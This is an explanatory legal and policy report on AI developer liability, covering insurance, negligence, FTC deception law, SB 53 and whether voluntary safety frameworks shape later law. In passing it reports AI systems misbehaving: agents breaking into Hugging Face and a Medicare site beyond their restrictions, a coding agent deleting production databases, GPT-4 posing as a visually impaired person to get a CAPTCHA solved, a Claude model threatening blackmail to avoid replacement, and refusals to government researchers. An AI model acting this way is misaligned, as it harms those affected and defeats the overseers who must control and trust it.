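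The evidence was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

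A military commander has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order, but the ordinary remedy is to buy a different product. The supply-chain risk designation also affects what other companies may use in their defence work. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The dispute concerned limits on what a customer may do with a model, so it gives developers no reason to weaken the security of their weights, which the Pentagon wants stronger.

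On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant one because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so one designation remains in force while an injunction blocks the other. According to Mondaq's analysis, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the order as an active requirement.

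### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers can require precautions as a condition of cover, much as fire insurers pressed factories to install sprinklers. Insurers are still deciding which AI-related losses to cover.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office released its first exclusions for generative AI. This American organisation drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the international standards body ISO. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), the main form excludes injuries, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from businesses' general liability policies. Insurers can choose whether to use it. Some have also sought approval for "absolute" exclusions in policies for company directors and professional errors, which would bar any claim that results from using AI.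 Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often cover AI expressly, but sometimes with a low limit, so a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

Many older policies don't mention AI. More than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in this "silent" cover, according to a study described in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). The study comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and its co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, according to *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026). But the spread of AI exclusions suggests that at least some insurers share the worry.

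Cyber insurance policies are a poor fit for AI agents because their wording tends to assume an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the firm's production databases in nine seconds. There was no attacker, so an insurer could argue that nothing had triggered the cover. The Hugging Face incident could raise the same difficulty for OpenAI, because the intruder at Hugging Face was OpenAI's own software and nobody had broken into OpenAI.

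| Seller | What it offers | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| CFC | Wording that expressly covers AI, within technology, professional and cyber policies | Businesses that buy those policies |
| Cowbell | A separate AI liability policy, available from 1 January 2027 | Small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents |
| Lloyd's of London | Cover for losses from AI "hallucinations", or invented answers | Businesses that rely on AI output |
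| AIUC | Certification and insurance for AI agents | Companies that build or deploy agents |

Cowbell's policy is unusually explicit about agents. It covers cases where an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. It can also cover claims for bodily injury and property damage, which the new general liability exclusions remove from coverage.

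### AIUC-1

AIUC ties its insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1. One founder was an early Anthropic employee and the other was METR's chief operating officer, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. The company puts an agent through about 5,000 tests, including attempts to get it to ignore its restrictions, invent facts or leak confidential data. AI runs and analyses many of the tests, and people do the final check.

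AIUC does the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, and an outside firm audits the customer's policies and controls. Schellman, one such firm, says that AIUC-1 requires new tests of the agent every quarter, which makes the certificate less likely to go out of date than one based on a yearly visit. BSI offers the same kind of audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, is paid to test against it and sells insurance to those who pass. Credit-rating agencies also took money from the companies whose products they rated, and they gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC has an incentive the agencies lacked, because it loses money if a certified AI agent causes an insured loss. That incentive weakens as other insurers carry more of the risk, so buyers have reason to ask how much they carry.

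AIUC-1 comes closer to a standard than most developers' promises do. It is fairly specific, outsiders check compliance, and a company that fails can lose its certificate. But it covers agents as products. For instance, Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accountants and auditors, announced that it had been certified in May. The tests do not assess how a frontier developer guards its weights or contains its models during training.

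### Insurance for frontier developers

None of the new products described above is designed for the risks of training frontier models, though developers do buy some insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, but one of its sources said the figure was much lower. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, more than 300 times OpenAI's reported maximum.

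When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors about this gap, saying that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The filing also calls the market for AI insurance nascent and says that cover for some liabilities may be unavailable on reasonable terms or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

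An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Insurers rely on most customers not having large losses at the same time, and a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of them on the same day.

Policy limits also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst losses. An insurer that covers up to $300 million has a reason to prevent a loss of that size, but it pays no more if the damage reaches $100 billion. It may therefore concentrate on smaller failures that happen often enough to price.

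Insurers could help with containment. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests questions for them to ask after the Hugging Face attack, such as whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops an agent from going beyond its scope. If a developer needed good answers to get affordable cover, it would have a commercial reason to fix the faults that OpenAI had in July. These are a law firm's suggestions, and no insurer is yet known to impose them on a frontier developer.

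### Industry custom in court

A person harmed by a developer's carelessness can sue for negligence. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their injury. The standard of care is the caution a court expects of a reasonable company. Courts judge this partly by what similar companies do, so an industry norm can acquire legal force without legislation.

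The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs, including the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs in the area had received radio warnings and taken shelter. These two had no working radio receivers, which few tug owners supplied at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable. He wrote that common practice usually amounts to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Reliable receivers were cheap, and it was ultimately for the courts to decide whether a tug needed one.

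The American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that judges often follow, takes the same position. Following custom is evidence that a company was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

If most developers isolate their agents during hacking tests and one does not, people harmed by that developer's agents could use its rivals' practice against it in court. If no developer isolated its agents, the company could cite that in its defence, but a judge or jury could still find the whole industry careless. A published framework is only indirect evidence of industry custom, which is what companies do. It may be more damaging as proof of what a company foresaw. A developer that has published a threshold for automated cyberattacks will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected such an attack.

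A company that breached its own framework would not automatically be negligent. American courts often let a jury hear that a company broke an internal rule, but they generally do not let the rule define reasonable care. Otherwise, a company with strict rules could be worse off in court than one with none.

### Hand's formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, the burden should be compared with only the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

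In a hypothetical case, only one of six developers physically limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold its model's weights. A seventh developer does not, and thieves copy its model and use it to attack other companies. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of the limit | Yearly chance of theft without and with it | Harm to others from a theft | Expected harm avoided per year | Careless to skip it? |
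|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $4 million | 3%, then 1% | $500 million | $10 million | Yes |
| The limit also slows research | $13 million | 3%, then 1% | $500 million | $10 million | No |
| The limit barely works | $4 million | 3%, then 2.5% | $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| It slows research, but the model is far more dangerous | $13 million | 3%, then 1% | $5 billion | $100 million | Yes |

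In the starting case, the limit reduces the chance of theft by two percentage points. Two per cent of $500 million is $10 million, well above the $4 million cost, so the developer was careless even though five of the six others made the same choice. Their choice still matters as evidence, because they may have tried the limit and found that it cost more or worked less well than its supporters claimed.

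Nobody knows the true figures for a real developer, and small changes in them reverse the answer. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure, so each side could probably find a credible expert witness. Juries also rarely do the arithmetic. The formula is mainly useful for showing what the two sides need to argue about. It also suggests that a developer should take more care as its models become more dangerous, whatever its rivals do.

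Besides proving that the developer was careless, the claimants would have to show that the attackers used the stolen model and that the theft was foreseeable enough to make the developer liable. Many American courts also refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, which cyberattacks often cause. If the harm exceeded the developer's assets, the victims could not collect the rest.

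No court appears to have used a frontier developer's safety framework to set the standard of care by early December 2026. One of the closest decisions came in 2024, in a small Canadian claim against Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a discount. The tribunal found, without relying on an AI standard, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Lawsuits over harm to individual users may produce a ruling on a developer's safety practices before a lawsuit over a catastrophe does. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o. A safe harbour of the kind first proposed in California's SB 813 would take some of these questions away from juries.

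### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

A company that breaks a promise can violate consumer protection law even if nobody is hurt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

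Zoom, the video-meeting company, is a useful precedent for how an FTC order can turn a voluntary promise into a binding duty with outside checks. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have kept even Zoom from reading users' meetings, but the FTC alleged in 2020 that the company held keys that could give it access. Zoom settled without paying a fine, and agreed to run a security programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, but it can obtain an order lasting 20 years and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

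A developer that told customers "we monitor every agent during testing" could face a deception claim if it had left the monitoring off. Deception law, like SB 53, therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and a person who uses a chatbot to plan meals may never have heard of the company's safety framework. A business customer choosing a supplier for sensitive work could more easily testify that the promise mattered.

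The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if the company has not broken a promise. It must show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by other benefits. The agency has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes. It is less clear whether an agent's attack on a government website injures consumers in this sense.

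### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year and also covers METR. METR does not sell chatbots, so the FTC may mainly want METR's records of the incidents it investigated. Other evaluators will notice that a regulator could demand their notes too.

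On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing material would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the FTC did not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them.

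The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said that in logs of the incidents, the systems were following instructions rather than acting on their own. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions. But his conclusion that companies should be held responsible for the harm does not depend on this claim, because a developer chooses the test, the permissions and the monitoring whether or not an agent then does something unexpected.

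The FTC had announced no formal action against either company by 4 November, and it does not appear to have brought a case by early December. States have moved faster, though on a different subject. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October over ChatGPT's alleged harm to minors. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says they relied on consumer protection laws. Many such laws allow penalties for a first violation, which gives states more leverage at the start of a case than the FTC has.

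Anthropic's planned share sale would expose it to lawsuits from investors, who can sue over a materially false statement in a share offering, including one about safety. The company has some protection because it warned in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*), so a shareholder would find it hard to claim that the danger wasn't disclosed. However, American courts have allowed claims against companies that described a problem as a future possibility when it had already happened, so a developer's account of its past incidents needs to be complete.

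## Whether voluntary commitments shape later law

Courts have yet to rely on developers' safety frameworks, but legislators have borrowed from them openly. In September 2025, while SB 53 awaited the governor's signature, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, wrote that his bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". If that is right, a promise that nobody can enforce may still matter, because a later law can enforce it. The argument runs:

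1. Frontier developers adopted certain practices before any law required them.
2. Later laws and codes require the same practices in recognisable terms.
3. Without the practices, those laws would have come later or said something else.
4. So the voluntary commitments shaped the law.

The conclusion is only about whether voluntary commitments influence law. A commitment could also make a law worse, for instance by leading legislators to require too little.

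### Whether the practice came first

Safety frameworks began with *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR, an evaluator then called ARC Evals, published in September 2023. METR asked each developer to state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. METR said a good policy would cover limits, protections, testing, the response if protections fell behind, and a way for others to verify that the company was following it. In one of METR's examples, a developer that could not stop users from getting help with biological weapons would have to withhold the model even from its own staff.

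METR hoped from the start that voluntary policies would be a "testbed" for regulation, and that regulators could learn from the people who had run them. In the original wording, preserved in ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies*, METR called the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some readers worried that this made the policies sound like a good substitute for regulation. In October 2023 METR rewrote the passage to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation, "now or in the future".

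Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks by the end of 2023, well before any law required one. But politicians were already discussing responsible scaling, and METR's first footnote cites a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary. Most other companies waited until after the Seoul summit. The first premise is therefore true of the earliest frameworks, but most developers adopted theirs after a government asked.

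### One requirement from 2023 to 2026

The duty to write a framework with thresholds is the best test of whether laws repeat what companies had already promised. The table compares how six documents treat this duty. Its quotations come from METR, the UK government's 2023 menu and Seoul announcement, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and Piper Alderman's account of the Australian plan.

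| Document | Thresholds | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | "which specific observations about dangerous capabilities" would make further scaling unsafe | The developer should be "prepared to pause further capability improvements" |
| UK government's *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | "specific, testable observations" | "Making preparations to pause development and/or deployment" |
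| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risks that would be "deemed intolerable" | "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Measurable "systemic risk tiers" | The signatory goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "Defining and assessing thresholds" | The framework describes how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" |
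| Australia's plan, November 2026 | None mentioned, but companies must "maintain and publish safety and security frameworks" | Not stated |

The British paper put these ideas into a government document within about a month of METR's proposal. Leading companies had already promised six of its nine processes in July 2023, but responsible capability scaling was an addition. The UK government also suggested that developers tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. Britain then co-hosted the Seoul summit, where companies promised the UK government and its partners that they would publish thresholds.

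Similar wording alone does not prove that a law drew on voluntary commitments, since thresholds are common in risk management. But it is unusual to combine a company-written document, definitions of dangerous capabilities, and safeguards attached to each capability. California's legislators also acknowledged in their findings that developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* concluded that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies "already claim to follow".

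The claim may overstate the law's continuity with existing practice. According to Lawfare, only a few frontier developers were already following the practices, so the law required the others to change. Wiener's office also had a reason to stress continuity, because it was seeking the signature of a governor who had vetoed the senator's previous AI bill.

Later rules have preserved the thresholds much better than the commitment to stop. The EU code keeps a version of the Seoul promise, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it decides whether to proceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company finds one in a model already in use. METR had expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves,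 but California's legislature required less than the companies had promised.

### New duties and abandoned pledges

Some legal duties have no obvious precedent in voluntary commitments. SB 53 requires companies to report models that deceive their developers, a rule that Wiener's office described as a world first. Companies had promised the White House that they would share information about risks with governments, but in less specific terms. The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data went against the industry trend. In 2023, for example, OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data.

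Voluntary practice may still have influenced the rule on deception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, illustrates the danger of losing control of AI with examples from companies' system cards. In one, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. In another, a Claude 4 model indicated in a test that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The companies published these results before SB 53 became law. A voluntary report can give legislators evidence for a new duty even if no company has promised to accept it.

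Other pledges have been left out of legislation. SB 53 does not require companies to reward outsiders who find flaws, or to research AI's risks to society, though both were White House commitments. METR had also proposed that developers that felt forced by careless rivals to keep scaling should do so only if they told their employees, their board and the authorities that their scaling was no longer safe. SB 53 does not require this notice, though it would be very useful to a regulator.

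Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". In February 2026, Anthropic publicly removed its own pledge to pause. The statement was therefore correct, but the law had preserved the practice of publishing a framework, not the pledge in it. The second premise therefore holds for duties to write and disclose things but is much weaker for duties to hold back a model.

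### What might have happened without the commitments

The third premise is the hardest to test because it concerns what the law would have been without the voluntary commitments. Three other explanations could account for much of the resemblance.

The same experts may have brought the same ideas to companies and governments. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind its proposal, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. After his 2024 veto, California Governor Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* reports that Wiener's office changed his bill to "more closely align" with the group's report.

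This explanation is plausible, but commitments may still have influenced the law. An adviser who recommends a new duty is more persuasive if several companies already perform it. The explanation would refute the original argument only if the advisers would have made the same recommendations, and legislators would have accepted them, without any working examples.

Legislators may have required what companies were already doing because it would cost little and few would resist. The changes to SB 53 support this explanation. Legislators kept the requirements for frameworks and system cards but dropped compulsory independent audits, which were not yet normal practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that it and others already followed. But cost cannot explain every choice. Legislators left out rewards for finding flaws, which are cheap and familiar to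 software companies, and kept regular reports on risks from internal use, which three trade associations called unnecessarily frequent.

If cost was the main reason, the commitments did shape the law, but in a less flattering way than their supporters suggest. They determined which rules were politically easy to adopt, whether or not those rules were the most useful.

**Incidents.** A frightening event can produce a law without any help from earlier promises. This cannot explain SB 53, which Newsom signed nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare statistics site. Australia is a better candidate, but the order of events there is complicated:

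- In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, in a paper announced in the Australian Government's *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*. It issued a voluntary AI safety standard the same day.
- In December 2025 it abandoned the mandatory guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported.
- In July 2026 it reversed course and announced a set of national standards in the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* described these as mandatory and expected legislation early in 2027.
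- In September OpenAI told the government about the June break-in.
- In November ministers proposed specific duties for frontier developers and a new regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* traces the regulator to the investigation into the break-in.

Australia decided to legislate before ministers knew about the incident, and the bill's expected date did not change afterwards. The incident probably explains the regulator and the urgency about reporting, but not why the government chose published frameworks as one of the duties. That duty looks borrowed from existing practice.

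These cases reasonably support the claim that the laws would have had different requirements without voluntary commitments. It is doubtful that they would have come later. EU negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, when hardly any company had published a framework. Two months later, Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers to have a means of shutting a model down and to undergo outside audits, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Legislators were willing to regulate when there was very little industry practice to copy, and California's first attempt was stricter than the law it eventually enacted.

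### The case that promises delay or weaken law

That history fits an opposing view, that voluntary schemes give politicians an excuse to do less. The clearest attempt to use one this way came in November 2023, when Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models instead of binding rules in the AI Act, with no sanctions at first. The final Act does contain binding duties and fines. But industry helped write the code that became the main guide to those duties, so the proposal may have had some effect on the compromise.

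California has an unusually good public record of a bill getting weaker. The Assembly committee listed changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They:

- dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors without them;
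- let companies send assessments of internal risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The last change is one reason that an attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside the reporting rules. The trade associations wanted further concessions, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

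This record shows that lobbying weakened the bill, but not that lobbyists used voluntary commitments to do it. In the passages the committee quotes, opponents complained about trade secrets, penalties and scope, and did not argue that companies' promises made a law unnecessary. Newsom did not make that argument either in his veto message on SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and lacked an empirical basis, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". Anthropic's letter on SB 53 came close to arguing the opposite, warning that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back" their safety programmes.

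Companies can also influence legislation by supporting it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the White House commitments and the state laws as foundations for a federal statute, and accepts that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". It proposes annual audits and a compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI supports legislation, and some of the duties it proposes go beyond SB 53, but it is trying to ensure in advance that the final decision on release stays with the developer.

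Political scientists and economists have studied how companies in other fields regulate themselves under the threat of legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that reduce pollution voluntarily to discourage citizens from campaigning for a law. Because campaigning is costly, a company needs to do only enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. Using US data on toxic emissions, the paper shows that companies cut pollution more where membership of conservation groups suggested a stronger threat of regulation. This can benefit everyone, since the public gets cleaner air without the expense of a political fight. But the benefit depends on companies actually reducing pollution, which outsiders could measure in this case. The result is less reassuring for promises about model weights because outsiders can hardly check whether companies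 keep them.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the political effect more directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In their experiments, they described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Experiments on hypothetical policies cannot show how a legislature will vote, but the finding about participation is fairly consistent with events in frontier AI. Several developers missed the Seoul deadline, and California's legislators cited inconsistent reporting as a reason for SB 53. Full participation and consistent reporting might have strengthened the case against the law.

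In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The EU's goal had been 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. Governments accepted the promise but kept the option of legislating. By 2008 the average was still about 154 grams. In 2009 the EU passed a binding target of 130 grams, phased in by 2015, with fines for each gram above a manufacturer's limit.

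The promise probably delayed a binding rule by several years. It also shaped the rule, since the law kept the industry's basic measure, an average across new cars in an official laboratory test. Both theses therefore hold for this agreement. Official emissions fell faster under the law than they had under the promise, although part of the improvement appeared only in the laboratory, because carmakers improved their test results more than they reduced emissions on the road. Frontier AI may turn out similarly, but its developers have not promised a comparable number. The carmakers had, so everyone could see that they had missed it.

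### Whether incumbents write rules for their own benefit

A different objection is that established companies want regulation and write it to suit themselves. This theory is known as regulatory capture. Its classic version, George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors.

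The toy industry shows how this can happen without a conspiracy. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded the next year by requiring independent laboratories to test children's products. The law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the regulator gave approval, and Mattel got it. Small workshops that had never used lead paint had to pay outside laboratories until Congress eased the rules for them in 2011.

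Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its thresholds protect small firms. The main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, which legislators raised from $100 million. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report, with details such as the release date and supported languages. The legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A start-up that crosses the revenue threshold can afford a framework, so SB 53 is a poor example of a barrier to entry.

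The trade associations objected that the bill exempted small companies with powerful models, and gave DeepSeek as an example. A capture theorist would expect large companies to ask for their smaller competitors to be regulated. But Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The objection alone therefore doesn't show whether the associations were acting out of self-interest or concern about safety.

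Critics also tend to complain both that incumbents obtain rules too expensive for their rivals and that they obtain rules too weak to change their own behaviour. It is hard to make both complaints about the same rule. A duty to publish what a company already publishes is too weak to change that company's behaviour, so it excludes almost nobody. The complaint about expense would apply better to a costly security standard or a compulsory certificate, especially if the leading developers ran the body that issued the certificate.

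### Evidence that would separate these accounts

Drafting records would help most in showing whether voluntary commitments shaped a law. If a clause took its wording from a company's framework, successive drafts and submissions should show when that wording first appeared and who suggested it. California publishes every version of a bill but exempts much of legislators' correspondence from disclosure, so historians may have to rely on interviews.

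Comparing laws on different subjects could test the delay thesis. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Developers had made no comparably detailed joint commitments on that subject, and reports of teenagers' suicides had alarmed the public. Injured people can sue companies under SB 243, but not under SB 53. Voluntary commitments could explain this difference if they soften later laws, but so could a tendency among legislators to respond more strongly to identifiable victims. A single pair of laws cannot show which explanation is right, though a study of many subjects and states might.

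The next few years will provide some tests too. Australia's assistant minister Andrew Charlton argued in October 2026 that voluntary codes are often too weak under competitive pressure, according to iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026). He wants the state to set a standard for each company's safety process. If the Australian bill lets developers choose their own thresholds, that would suggest that existing practice limits even a government that distrusts it. A duty to withhold dangerous models would suggest the opposite, since the leading American companies have weakened their own promises to do so. In the United States, the test is whether companies cite the White House accord as a reason to pass a law, as its text suggests, or as a reason not to.

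California will also begin its yearly review of SB 53's definitions in 2027. The capture thesis will look stronger if the largest developers ask the state to cover smaller rivals whose models pose little danger, and weaker if they ask it to cover only dangerous models, regardless of who makes them.
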